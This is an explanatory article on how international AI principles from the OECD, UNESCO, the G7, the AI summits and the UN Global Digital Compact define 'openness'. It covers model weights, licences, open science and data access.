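# How "openness" is defined in international AI principles

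## What can be open in AI, and which texts speak of it

In artificial intelligence, "openness" usually means that a developer lets other people use, examine or change some or all of a model's components. The term comes from open-source software, whose developers publish their code for anyone to reuse. Governments have since written it into recommendations, ministerial statements, summit declarations, United Nations resolutions and laws, without settling what it covers. The digital ministers of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, acknowledged in their *Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language* (2026) that the meaning of open-weight or open source AI "remains contested". In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still recorded no single agreed definition.

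Most of the government texts are principle documents, which state shared aims and usually have no legal force. Such a text may use "open" in passing, or it may give an operative definition, which is wording precise enough to decide whether a particular release counts as open. Readers need some knowledge of what a developer can release to tell the two apart.

### The parts of a model

A developer trains a model by running a program that adjusts numbers, often billions of them, until the model's output fits the patterns in a large body of data. These numbers, called weights, hold what the model has learned. A separate program, called deployment code or inference code, loads the weights and computes an answer to each request. The definitions in the table follow the G7's glossary where it has them. The account of how each part can be used draws on *AI Openness* (2025), a primer for policymakers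 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of 38 mostly wealthy countries.

| Part | What it is | What it lets its holder do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numerical parameters learned in training | Run the model on one's own machines and, with further training, change its behaviour |
| Deployment code | The code that runs the model | Use the weights without writing new software for them |
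| Training code | The code that prepares the data and trains the model, with its settings | See how the developer made the model, and train an equivalent given data and computing power |
| Training data | The material the model learned from | Look for private, copyrighted or skewed material, and repeat the training |
| Information about the data | A description of the data's origin, selection and processing, with directions to whatever others can obtain | Judge the data without holding it, and assemble a similar set |
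| Research papers and other documentation | Accounts of the method, the test results and the known limits | Understand and criticise the method, or imitate it at one's own expense |

The parts differ greatly in how useful they are on their own. The OECD points out that anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture (the model's mathematical layout) can write new deployment code or have a chatbot write it. Withholding only that code therefore restricts others little, while withholding the weights restricts them far more. Some developers have published training and deployment code without the weights, but this helps only those with enough data and computing power to train an equivalent model, and few have enough to train an advanced one. Someone who has the weights but not the training data can run and alter the model but cannot check what it was trained on.

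Other lists are more detailed. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, lists 17 components in its Model Openness Framework, including evaluation code, sample outputs and a configuration file. The G7 ministers agreed on five elements, one of which, restrictions on use, is a term of the licence rather than part of the model.

### What, on what terms, and to whom

"Open" conflates three facts about a release: which parts the developer releases, what recipients may do with them, and who can get them. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the current argument as being over which elements developers disclose, to whom and under what conditions.

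A company may publish a research paper on how it built a model but offer the model itself only through a paid online service. Anyone may read the paper, but nobody outside the company has the weights. Customers send text to the company's servers and get text back, under a contract that lets the company forbid certain uses, raise the price or close an account. People who have these facts right could still disagree about whether the model is open. An official who cares about scientific publication could call it open because of the paper, and one who cares about wide use could call it open because anyone with a credit card can try it. A hospital engineer who wants to run it without sending patient records elsewhere would call it closed.

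The OECD gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of models whose developers kept the power to enforce rules on users by sharing the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the company's servers. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) observes that downloading a model gives the user privacy and independence from the supplier that an API does not guarantee.

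Downloadable models also vary in their terms and audience. Meta let people download the weights of its Llama 2 model under a licence that rules out some uses, and the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, criticised the company for calling the model open source. Other developers let only certain users download their models. Terms and audience overlap, since a licence can exclude a class of people or a country, but a licence applies only after someone has a copy, while a restriction on downloads controls who can get one.

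### The four freedoms and the trouble with weights

Software has a strict and well-tested answer on terms. The Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms that every user must have, numbered from zero for historical reasons:

- freedom 0, to run the program for any purpose;
- freedom 1, to study how it works and change it;
- freedom 2, to redistribute copies;
- freedom 3, to distribute one's modified versions.

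"Free" here refers to liberty, and a seller may charge for copies. The Foundation first published its definition in 1986. The OSI published its "open source" definition in 1998, based on a different philosophy but with nearly the same practical effect. Under both definitions, a licence may not limit who uses the software or for what purpose.

Freedoms 1 and 3 depend on access to source code, which the Free Software Foundation defines as the preferred form of a program for making changes. In ordinary software, this form is easy to identify. Programmers write source code, a compiler turns it into machine instructions that are very hard to read, and anyone who wants to change the program goes back to the source. A model's weights are produced by training rather than written by a programmer, and people disagree about what the preferred form for changing them would be.

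One answer is the training data and the code that processed it. On this view, weights are more like a compiled program than its source code. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) describes the difference as one between a complete blueprint and a finished artifact. Kooyman and Siewicz, in *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, hold that the non-software parts of machine learning have no equivalent of source code. They still conclude that training data should be free, because users ought to be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as train it further.

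The other answer is the weights themselves. *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025), a message to a mailing list of Debian, the volunteer project behind a free operating system, gives the example of the writer's spam filter. The writer regularly adjusts the filter by updating its weights, but has not kept all the messages it learned from. A post on the OSI's forum, *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, finds some support for this answer in the Foundation's position. The Foundation accepts that a developer may have valid moral reasons to withhold data such as medical records. It would still call the application nonfree, though using it might be excusable.

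Both camps seem right, but about different kinds of change. People who want a model to write better legal letters can and do start from the weights, but anyone who wants to know what the model would be like if it had been trained without a certain archive needs the data.

The other freedoms are also hard to apply to AI models. People study a program by reading it, but they cannot read weights in that way. Changing a large model takes computing power, so a licence may permit changes that few people can make. Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, count this as a failure of openness even though the release looks open on paper. Most free software licences rest on copyright, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) considers copyright in weights less certain than copyright in code because copyright requires a human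 author, though no court has settled the point. If courts refuse copyright in weights, a permissive licence may grant permissions that nobody needed, and a restrictive one may bind only those who accepted it as a contract. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) therefore treats the licence on the weights as the most contested part of a release.

Freedom 0 is the freedom to run a program for any purpose. Some developers adopt "Responsible AI" licences that forbid listed uses such as surveillance or crime prediction. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reports that the Foundation rejects these licences as nonfree and unethical. AI is dual-use, meaning it can serve harmful ends as well as good ones, so allowing its use "for any purpose" is a bigger commitment than it was for a text editor.

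### Transparency and open process

"Openness" is also often used to mean transparency, which is telling people about a system. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) states that those who develop or operate AI should explain what a system can and cannot do, make people aware when they are dealing with one, and give anyone it harms enough information to challenge the result. A company can do all of this without releasing a model's weights, and a hobbyist can post weights with no documentation and do none of it. The two ideas sometimes overlap. Publishing the training data serves both, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the sharing of data and model architectures among its examples of institutional transparency.

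An open process lets many people take part in decisions. When the OECD asks governments to encourage "open multi-stakeholder initiatives", "open" describes who may join the discussion, not what anyone releases. Software developers have long distinguished between open participation and open release. The Free Software Foundation's Freedom 3 covers distributing one's own modified version of a program, and the foundation has clarified that it gives no right to join someone else's project. Paris and colleagues note that the OSI's definition of open source AI likewise mentions collaborative improvement as a benefit but does not require collaborative development.

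### Ninety-eight concepts of openness

The same study, by Paris and two colleagues at McGill University, is the most systematic attempt to establish the range of meanings the word has. They searched three bibliographic databases for articles from 1980 to 2024 with "open" or "openness" in the title. This yielded 555,216 abstracts, of which 224,123 remained after they removed duplicates and irrelevant entries. They sorted these into 80 topics using topic modelling, a statistical technique that groups texts by the words they share. The researchers then read abstracts from each topic and picked out at most two concepts per topic, 98 in all. For each concept, they gathered at least five formal definitions from the scholarly literature and grouped these by theme.

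The count of 98 depends partly on the cap of two per topic, and the list includes open fractures, open circuits and open water, so it does not represent 98 rival meanings within AI. The researchers say the list is not exhaustive and misses concepts discussed mainly outside English or outside academic writing.

The taxonomy is more useful than the count. Its three themes are interactivity (outsiders can access, inspect, share, reuse or help build the technology), freedom (fewer obstacles and less interference) and inclusiveness (fairness, diversity and a wider spread of power). Across these themes, openness can be defined in three ways. A definition can list properties, such as having a published model card (a short document describing the model), actions people can take, such as modifying the model, or hoped-for effects, such as democratisation.

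Paris and colleagues find that people discussing openness in AI focus on access, inspection, reuse, non-interference and democratisation, and say less about autonomy, fairness and diversity. People also neglect what the researchers call non-isolation, which means having a porous boundary, as an open wound does. Such a boundary can leak or let attackers in. People argue about whether a model is open but rarely about whether an organisation or the field is. Opening a model may not be enough, just as free textbooks do little for a student with no time to study. The researchers don't think AI should adopt every meaning of openness they found. Strict non-interference, for example, would mean removing rules on how people use models.

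They recommend that a definition give properties, actions and effects together, and Paris and Rismani illustrate why in the follow-up with an invented case. An organisation releases the weights, code and training data of a model for a minority dialect, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, share and modify them. The dialect's speakers may still lack the money or skills to adapt the model, or may not know that "open source" means they can. The release would then have the properties of openness without the hoped-for effect. Government texts often start with an effect instead, such as inclusion, but this does not specify which files to release.

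### The documents and their force

Governments use the word in documents of unequal force, and the way they negotiate each kind affects how exact the wording can be.

OECD recommendations are not legally binding, unlike OECD decisions, which bind member countries. The OECD describes a recommendation as a political commitment that adhering governments are expected to do their best to carry out. The AI recommendation took about a year to draft. A group of more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions and elsewhere met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, a committee of member states turned their work into a draft, and ministers adopted it in May 2019. Countries outside the OECD may also adhere to the recommendation.

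A summit declaration is usually quicker and looser. The host government circulates a draft, delegations negotiate it before the leaders meet, and a country that dislikes the result can decline to endorse it. The commitment is again political. Ministerial statements work much the same way. The G7 ministers describe their Vision on openness as a "non-binding reference". They approved it in Paris on 29 May 2026 after a three-month partnership with the Open Source Initiative, which was unusually involved for an outside body that has its own definition to defend.

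In the United Nations General Assembly, one or more states propose a draft resolution, diplomats from all member states negotiate it, and the Assembly adopts it by vote or consensus. The Assembly can only make recommendations on a subject like AI.

A legislature passes a statute by majority vote. The statute binds the people it covers, and regulators and courts enforce it. If a law exempts "open-source" models from a duty, some company will gain or lose depending on what the phrase means, and if legislators don't define it, a judge will have to. Negotiators of a consensus text face less pressure to define their terms, and they can often agree more easily on a word that each delegation can read in its own way.

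### Three tests

The same three tests apply to every text discussed below.

- **Does it name components?** A text passes if a reader can tell whether it concerns weights, code, data, papers or something else.
- **Does it state terms?** This covers what recipients may do with the material and who may receive it, including whether they must pay.
- **Does it state limits?** Privacy, security or the danger of misuse may justify holding something back, and a text passes if it says when.

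The first two are close to the minimum that the G7 ministers ask of anyone who describes an AI as open, which is to state which components are available and whether restrictions apply. A bare call to "promote open AI" fails all three. That need not be a fault in a declaration about, say, helping poorer countries use the technology, but such a declaration gives no grounds for or against releasing any particular model's weights.

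## Open science and open data: the OECD and UNESCO recommendations

The OECD's AI recommendation, which ministers adopted in 2019, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It originally recommended open release only for datasets. In 2024, ministers added open science and open-source tools, two terms with long histories outside AI, without defining either. By then, the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) had adopted a detailed definition of open science and a separate recommendation on AI ethics that applies "open" mainly to data.

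### The words the OECD added in 2024

In 2019, recommendation 2.1 of the OECD text advised governments to consider long-term public investment, and to encourage private investment, in AI research and development (paragraph (a)) and in "open datasets that are representative and respect privacy and data protection" (paragraph (b)). The revision of 3 May 2024 kept both sentences but added "open science" to paragraph (a) and "open-source tools" to paragraph (b). The AI principles that leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed in June 2019 draw on the earlier wording, so they predate the mention of open source.

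The OECD (2024) explained the change in a progress report dated 24 April 2024, nine days before ministers adopted the revision. After reviewing what countries had done under 2.1, it concluded that the wording should recognise investment in open science and open-source tools, because AI's progress had depended heavily on both. It gives no further reason in its discussion of 2.1. The examples just before this conclusion are research grants (including France's €445 million programme for 2018 to 2022), national research institutes, and government data portals such as Data.gov in the United States, none of which involves releasing software or a model.

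So the OECD was looking back at how the field had grown. Researchers had published their methods, tested them on shared datasets and written their programs with common libraries such as PyTorch, and the OECD wanted governments to keep funding such work. This history is a good reason to fund a library but a much weaker reason to release the weights of an advanced model, which few people had done or could do for most of that period. The OECD seems to have regarded the addition as minor. Its summary of the 2024 changes has seven entries, from misinformation to environmental sustainability, and open science and open source are not among them.

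The rest of the sentence favours a narrow meaning of "open-source tool", though a reader could still argue that a downloadable language model qualifies because programmers build applications on it. Governments are to invest so that AI research is free of harmful bias and so that systems work together and follow common standards. Shared libraries, file formats and test suites help directly with the second aim, while a chatbot's weights help only incidentally. On either reading, the OECD is addressing governments as funders, so a company that keeps its model closed does not depart from 2.1. Neither does a government that considers funding open tools and decides against it.

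### Sharing "AI knowledge" as appropriate

The OECD recommendation includes models under the term "AI knowledge", which it defines as the skills and resources people need to understand and take part in an AI system's lifecycle, "such as data, code, algorithms, models, research, know-how". Weights fall under "models", because a model without its weights is only a design. The 2019 definition had the same list, and the 2024 revision added only a mention of managing risks.

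Recommendation 2.2 then calls on governments to foster "mechanisms for sharing AI knowledge, as appropriate". Recommendation 2.5 calls on them to work together to encourage such sharing across borders, again "as appropriate". The OECD does not indicate who judges what is appropriate, or how. The wording would cover free public release, but also private sharing, such as a ministry training foreign officials or a company giving its model weights to a government testing institute under a confidentiality agreement.

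The only sharing mechanism 2.2 names is the data trust, which the OECD describes as a way for individuals or organisations to manage, share and govern data collectively for a specific purpose. Members of a trust can decide who gets the data and why, which is controlled access rather than open data. The 2024 revision also added the word "inclusive" to the AI "ecosystem" in 2.2. The OECD meant this as access to AI resources for a diverse set of users. Time on a public supercomputer could provide that access without anyone releasing a model.

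### Three degrees of openness for data

The OECD has a far more exact vocabulary for data, set out in a separate recommendation in October 2021. The recommendation counts any "recorded information" as data, structured or not, such as text, images, sound or video. It treats openness as a matter of degree and defines three kinds of arrangement. An OECD guide to data policy explains that the degree depends on legal, technical and financial requirements together, so a generous licence may achieve little if people cannot afford the data or read the files. The right-hand column of the table applies the OECD's terms to model weights.

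| Arrangement | The OECD's terms for data | The same terms applied to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioned | The holder may limit who gets the data, what they use it for and how they reach it | A developer gives copies to approved researchers under contract |
| Non-discriminatory | Anyone can have the data, free or for a fee, on terms that do not depend on who they are | A developer sells copies to all comers at one price |
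| Open | Anyone can have the data free, in machine-readable form, and use it for any purpose | Anyone can download the weights free, under a licence that asks only for credit |

Under the operative definition in the last row, the holder of open data may impose only conditions that preserve its "integrity, provenance, attribution, and openness". The holder may therefore require users to credit the source and to pass the data on under equally open terms, but may not ban commercial or military use.

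Whether these recommendations apply to AI models depends on whether a model is data. The OECD's 2025 policy brief *Enhancing Access to and Sharing of Data* describes "certain AI models" as "a complex form of data", because training encodes recorded information in them. It says governments should therefore make these models "as open as possible" and "as closed as necessary" to protect interests such as national security, privacy and intellectual property. The brief does not specify which models it means, and it notes that national data strategies have rarely covered model sharing.

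The OECD's 2021 definition of access to data, "querying or retrieving" it, is ambiguous when applied to AI models. People who send questions to a model on a company's servers are querying it in the ordinary sense of the word. This probably does not count as access under the definition, because a database query returns part of the stored data, whereas a language model generates new text. But the OECD's wording does not settle the point. If such queries do count, a paid online service offered to everyone on equal terms gives non-discriminatory access to the model, even though no customer receives a copy of the weights. A company could use this reading to place its service higher on the scale than most researchers would.

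Licences that forbid particular uses are also hard to classify. If a developer gives everyone the weights free of charge but forbids surveillance, the arrangement is non-discriminatory because the terms are the same for every user. The terms also limit the purpose, however, which is a mark of conditioned access. The OECD's categories overlap here, but the release is not open under either of them. The AI recommendation cannot establish even that much about any release.

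### Data, code and standards in UNESCO's ethics recommendation

On 23 November 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted two recommendations at a conference in Paris. One, the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covers subjects from gender equality to robots in elderly care, and states apply it "on a voluntary basis". Its provisions on openness are scattered through the text, and each concerns something different.

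Under paragraph 38, the right amount of transparency depends on context, because transparency may conflict with "other principles such as privacy, safety and security". Paragraph 39 adds that where there are serious threats to human rights, transparency "may also require the sharing of code or datasets". In most arguments about releasing models, by contrast, danger is a reason to withhold something.

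The two paragraphs can conflict. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to choose which families to investigate for fraud, and evidence emerges that it singles out one ethnic group. Paragraph 39 supports a demand for the code and data. The supplier could cite paragraph 38 and reply that publishing the code would teach fraudsters how to avoid detection. UNESCO leaves room for a compromise because it does not specify who should receive the code and data. The supplier could show the code to a court or an independent auditor without publishing it. That would serve accountability well enough, but it would not make the system open in the programmers' sense.

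Paragraph 47 calls for "open standards", meaning technical specifications that anyone may read and follow, which let products from different makers work together. A company can follow an open standard for how other software connects to its model and still keep the model itself entirely closed.

Paragraphs 75 to 77, on data policy, come closest to asking for release. UNESCO wants states to "promote open data" and suggests open repositories for "publicly funded or publicly held data and source code". It also suggests that states invest in high-quality open datasets "if possible and feasible", with the consent of the people concerned where the law requires it. States should treat data as a "digital commons" where appropriate and encourage companies to share the data they collect, as appropriate, for research, innovation or public benefit. UNESCO repeats the request to companies in paragraph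 109, on behalf of scientists, especially those in poorer countries.

UNESCO thus asks public bodies for data and source code, but companies only for data, except in the grave cases in paragraph 39. None of these paragraphs mentions model weights. Paragraph 59 calls for "mechanisms for sharing AI knowledge, as appropriate", the OECD's phrase from 2019, but UNESCO did not adopt the OECD's definition of AI knowledge, which lists models.

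### What UNESCO means by open science

Member states also adopted UNESCO's *Recommendation on Open Science* (2021) that day, and readers of the OECD's revised wording would naturally consult it for the meaning of "open science". Paragraph 6 defines open science as "an inclusive construct" that combines movements and practices aiming to make scientific knowledge in many languages available and reusable for everyone, to increase collaboration and the sharing of information, and to let people outside the traditional scientific community take part in creating and evaluating knowledge.

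UNESCO's general definition of open science is too broad to determine whether a particular release is open, but paragraph 7 of its recommendation is more exact. It defines "open scientific knowledge" as open access to scientific publications, research data, metadata (descriptions of data), educational resources, software, source code and hardware. The material must be in the public domain or under a licence that allows people to reuse, adapt and distribute it. Everyone must be able to get it free of charge and as soon as possible, wherever they live and whatever their income. UNESCO considers a journal that gives immediate access only to those who pay inconsistent with the recommendation.

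AI comes up only in passing, as a tool for searching the scientific literature and as a skill for researchers to learn. In a later article on AI-driven science, UNESCO cites publishing "how the algorithms work and the training data they used" as an example of open science practice, and argues that the dominance of private companies discourages scientists from doing it. The example does not include releasing model weights.

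Paragraph 8 sets the limits. Access should be "as open as possible", and restrictions must be proportionate and justified. They are "only justifiable" on these grounds:

- the protection of human rights;
- national security;
- confidentiality;
- privacy and respect for the human subjects of research;
- legal process and public order;
- intellectual property rights;
- personal information;
- sacred and secret indigenous knowledge;
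- rare, threatened or endangered species.

The OECD's 2021 recommendation on data also mentions national security, privacy and intellectual property, but introduces them with "including", so governments may add other legitimate interests. UNESCO's list is closed, which was a choice made during drafting. In the first draft, UNESCO wrote that proportionate restrictions "are justifiable" on grounds such as national security, and it named trade secrets among the things to protect. The final version adds the word "only" before "justifiable" and omits both trade secrets and a phrase that had limited users to "any responsible purpose".

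Companies lost little from these changes. Confidentiality and intellectual property are still on the list, and most trade secrets would come under one or the other, although commercial advantage is not a ground in itself. Safety is not a separate ground either, so a developer who fears misuse has to argue from national security, public order or human rights.

The first draft provided only for loosening restrictions over time, while the final text also allows a holder to restrict access to data that was once available. A repository's managers can do this by closing an account or taking down a file, but it does not work well for weights, because people who have already downloaded a copy can go on using and sharing it.

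UNESCO also allows holders to share restricted data or code with specific users who meet criteria set by local, national or regional authorities. If the same rule applied to model weights, a public body rather than the developer would decide which researchers get them. Few AI companies have accepted such an arrangement.

### Does the definition cover a company's weights?

A company might train a language model with its own money, publish a paper reporting the test results, and withhold the weights. Paragraph 7 does not mention weights, so anyone applying it to this case must first decide whether weights are software, source code or research data.

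Model weights can be seen as software because the deployment code does nothing useful without them, which arguably makes them the larger part of the program. People can also modify them through further training, and many developers release them under software licences. However, UNESCO requires open source software to include its source code in the release, in a "human- and machine-readable and modifiable format". Machines can read weights and programmers can modify them, but people cannot read them, which favours the view that a model's source is its training code and data.

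If weights count as software, a company that released only its weights would therefore fall short of the definition. UNESCO adds that where code is part of a research process, others generally need open data and a description of the computing environment to reuse the code and replicate the work.

The case for treating weights as research data rests on paragraph 7(b), under which open research data include "both raw and processed" data, "numerical scores", analysis code and workflows. Weights are numbers that a program produces by processing text. The list is also expressly incomplete, and the OECD has taken the view that some models are data. There is a fair distinction between scores, records, images and sounds, which researchers collect as evidence about the world, and weights, which are a machine built from such evidence. But scientific practice does not observe this distinction. An economist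 who fits an equation to wage data publishes the resulting coefficients as findings, and weights are also fitted numbers, though vastly more numerous.

Treating weights as data seems to fit UNESCO's wording somewhat better than treating them as software, mainly because weights are clearly not human-readable. The requirements for data are also easier to meet. Open research data must be well described, machine-readable and free for anyone to use and redistribute, with acknowledgement as the only condition. A company could meet all of these requirements by releasing documented weights under a permissive licence, without disclosing any training data. Companies that want credit for releasing weights alone would therefore prefer to call them data, while critics who want to see what went into the model would prefer to call them software.

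A prior question is whether the company is doing science at all. UNESCO defines science as an organised attempt to discover how things work through objective study, with validation through peer review and the "sharing of findings and data". A company that trains a model to sell and publishes nothing about it hardly fits that description, so the less a company discloses, the weaker the case for applying open science principles to it. The company in the example has at least published a paper, and UNESCO says that the principles of open science "should also guide the research funded by the private sector".

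Even so, the company can probably keep its weights private, whether they count as software or data. UNESCO plainly expects only the paper to be open. It asks researchers to deposit the data and code behind a publication in an open repository only if that material already has an open licence or is in the public domain. The company can also claim intellectual property or confidentiality under paragraph 8. It should then show that complete secrecy is proportionate when it could give some researchers supervised access, but UNESCO doesn't say who would judge that argument.

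### Does it cover a university's?

Suppose that a public grant pays a university to train a model that detects disease in medical scans. This counts as science on any reading. In paragraph 16(b), UNESCO encourages states to ensure that knowledge from publicly funded research is "openly licensed or dedicated to the public domain". It lists research data, software and source code after the word "including", so weights can qualify as scientific knowledge even if they are none of these. Unlike the company, the university needs a strong reason to withhold its weights.

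In this case the classification affects how much the university should release. If the weights are data, it can publish them with good documentation and ask for acknowledgement. If they are software, it should also release the training code and as much of the training data as it can. Paragraph 8 allows the university to withhold the confidential scans to protect privacy, but UNESCO also asks data holders to develop anonymisation methods and supervised access systems so that others can use as much of such material as possible. Privacy may affect the weights too, since models sometimes memorise training records and can reproduce them.

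In 2021, the OECD revised its recommendation on publicly funded research data to cover the "bespoke algorithms, workflows, models, and software (including code)" that people need in order to interpret the data. If another hospital cannot make sense of the university's published measurements without the model, this wording covers the model. It less clearly covers a model that is the main product of the research rather than an aid to interpreting the data. Still, the OECD mentions models by name, which UNESCO does not.

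The university might instead want to sell an exclusive licence to a start-up. Its argument looks weak if it rests only on owning the intellectual property. Intellectual property is a permitted ground for restriction, and UNESCO makes its advice on publicly funded research subject to paragraph 8. But universities own rights in much of what they produce, so if ownership alone justified restricting access, hardly any publicly funded research would have to be open. UNESCO also warns states against the unfair "extraction of profit from publicly funded scientific activities". The university would have a better argument if no company would pay for the clinical trials without an exclusive licence, because the restriction would then be connected to a public benefit.

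UNESCO cannot compel either outcome. It asks member states to report on what they have done. In June 2026, it opened a platform meant partly to help countries monitor their progress, according to Research Information's *UNESCO launches open-source platform to advance global open science* (2026).

### The texts against the three tests

| Text | Does it name components? | Does it state terms? | Does it state limits? |
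|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI recommendation, 2019 | In part: "open datasets", and a list under "AI knowledge" that includes code and models | No | In part: privacy for datasets, "as appropriate" for AI knowledge |
| OECD AI recommendation, 2024 | In part: adds "open-source tools", undefined | No, beyond what "open-source" implies | As in 2019 |
| OECD data recommendation, 2021 | Yes for data; models only through the 2025 brief | Yes, in three degrees | Yes, with an incomplete list of grounds |
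| UNESCO ethics recommendation, 2021 | Yes for data and source code; not weights | No | In part: privacy, safety and security, weighed case by case |
| UNESCO open science recommendation, 2021 | Yes for data, software and source code; weights unclear | Yes | Yes, with a closed list of grounds |

The two recommendations that governments wrote about AI do worst on these tests, and the two about data and science in general do best. The reason is probably experience more than care in drafting. By 2021, governments and researchers had argued for some two decades over who may read journals and reuse datasets (UNESCO's preamble cites declarations on open access going back to 2002), so they knew which disputes a definition would have to settle. They had no comparable experience with model weights, and the OECD's 2024 revision added terms from the older debates to its AI text without their definitions.

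An official applying the 2024 wording can borrow those definitions, but they are clearer for some terms than for others. The OECD's own recommendation on data gives "open datasets" a clear meaning, and UNESCO's recommendation gives "open science" a fairly clear one, at least for papers, data and code. For "open-source tools", the software definitions work well when the tool is a programming library, but applying them to a trained model raises the dispute over source code. The OECD's 2025 primer on AI openness discusses weights at length, but it is an explanatory paper, and the governments that adhere to the AI recommendation have not made the primer's terms part of the text.

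## Openness as access for all countries: summit declarations and UN texts

At AI summits and the United Nations, "open" often means that every country can obtain AI and adapt it to its own needs. Many governments hope open release will make this possible, but it doesn't guarantee access, and countries can also gain access in other ways.

Suppose an agriculture ministry wants a system that answers farmers' questions by phone in a language that few models handle well. A foreign company offers its chatbot free for five years. Farmers could be using it within weeks, but the company can change the model, end the offer or decline to add the language. The ministry could instead download a model's weights and train it further on recordings of local speech. It would then control the result, but the download is of little use without the engineers, computers, electricity and recordings to do this.

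Some people in developing countries distrust the emphasis on access for this reason. Digital Watch's *Global Perspectives on Openness and Trust in AI* reports that Astha Kapoor, co-founder of the Indian research organisation Aapti Institute, warned a panel that openness can become a story about "adoption", which diverts money from fixing structural problems and may turn poorer countries into test-beds for other people's models. Ravneet Kaur of India's competition authority told the same panel that customers in AI markets risk lock-in, where they cannot easily leave a supplier, and that fair competition depends on access to data, computing power and skills.

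### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

The British government held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, mainly to discuss the dangers of the most capable models. All 28 countries present, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. The declaration does not mention open source, weights or open data. Its endorsers promised to support a network of scientific research on safety, which they called "internationally inclusive" rather than open, and a dialogue that would contribute "in an open manner" to wider discussions. The declaration covers access separately, as "bridging the digital divide" and helping developing countries build capacity. Open source was already being debated, and just before the summit Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement urging governments to treat openness as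 a way to make AI safer.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced two main government texts. Ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, and 27 countries and the EU endorsed a longer ministerial statement. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement. Governments now listed "inclusivity" as a goal alongside safety and innovation, but still did not call for open source or the release of weights. An annex on safety science mentions datasets only as something government institutes might exchange with one another.

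A separate set of commitments made in Seoul does mention weights. In it, 16 companies promised to invest in security to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". This wording excludes weights that have already been released, so Meta and the French developer Mistral AI, which offered some of their weights for download, could make the same promise as Anthropic, which offered none.

Openness became a stated aim in Paris in February 2025, when the EU, the African Union Commission and about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. One of their priorities was to ensure that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They also listed "openness and transparency" among the subjects that a new platform for public-interest AI would support, along with data, model development and computing power. They did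 not explain what would make AI open or mention model weights.

The United States and Britain declined to sign, though neither gave the word "open" as its reason. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. In a speech at the summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation.

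### New Delhi, word by word

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026. Ninety countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, endorsed the declaration, according to the version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). NewsX (2026) reported a first official count of 88 countries and organisations. The endorsers include China and Russia, as well as the United States and Britain, the two governments that had refused the Paris text.

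In a passage on economic growth, the endorsers write that "open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate", along with the spread of practical uses of AI, "can contribute" to making AI systems easier to expand, copy and adapt in different parts of the economy. They define none of these terms.

The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that officials in Brussels sent to member states' delegations on 10 February, nine days before the date on the adopted text. The open-source sentence is identical in both. The draft has blanks for the endorsing countries, and the other differences are small language corrections, such as "complimentarily" becoming "complementarity". The word "revised" implies an earlier version, so any bargaining over open source had probably ended by 10 February.

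Each part of the sentence weakens it as a statement about models:

- **"Applications".** An application is a finished product, such as a program that helps clinics schedule appointments. Its developer can publish all of its code under an open-source licence while the program sends every request to a closed model on a company's servers. The result is arguably an open-source AI application, although nobody outside the company has the weights.
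- **"Other accessible AI approaches".** The word "other" makes open source one kind of accessibility among several. A cheap subscription could be another.
- **"Where appropriate".** The endorsers give no test of what is appropriate and name nobody to apply one.
- **"Can contribute".** This is a statement about what may happen, and nobody promises to do anything.

The rest of the declaration says more about access than about release. In a section on "democratizing AI resources", the endorsers recognise the importance of making AI resources more affordable and easier to obtain, so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy AI". They also "take note" of a charter on the subject, which they describe as voluntary and non-binding. In diplomatic usage, taking note of a document stops short of endorsing it. The passage closest to describing open release is about the Trusted AI Commons, a collection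 of technical resources, tools and benchmarks "that all can access and adapt to their contexts". However, that passage is about tools for making AI trustworthy rather than the models themselves.

News reports made the declaration's wording sound stronger than it was. EnterpriseAM reported that the declaration "endorsed open-source AI" and highlighted access to open-source models as a critical need for emerging economies. A caption in NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision* (2026) refers to "open and accessible AI ecosystems". The adopted text does not contain the phrases "open-source models" or "open and accessible". An official who relied on the coverage could conclude that 90 governments had backed the release of models.

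### Digital public goods in the Global Digital Compact

The *Global Digital Compact*, an agreement on digital cooperation that the UN's 193 member states had already negotiated, is more specific. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote in September 2024, as an annex to the Pact for the Future, after setting aside a Russian amendment to the Pact.

In the Compact, member states list "open artificial intelligence models" among five kinds of digital public goods, which are digital resources that anyone can take and reuse. The other four are open-source software, open data, open standards and open content. All of them must respect privacy and applicable international laws, standards and best practices, and must "do no harm". Openness here means access, which member states value because it lets societies direct digital technologies towards their own development needs.

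The list and the conditions come almost unchanged from the UN Secretary-General's *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, published in June 2020. At the time, few people outside the field had used a large language model, and an open AI model was more likely to be a small program for recognising crop disease or translating a sentence. By the time governments adopted the phrase in 2024, it also covered general-purpose models with billions of weights, but they did not define it.

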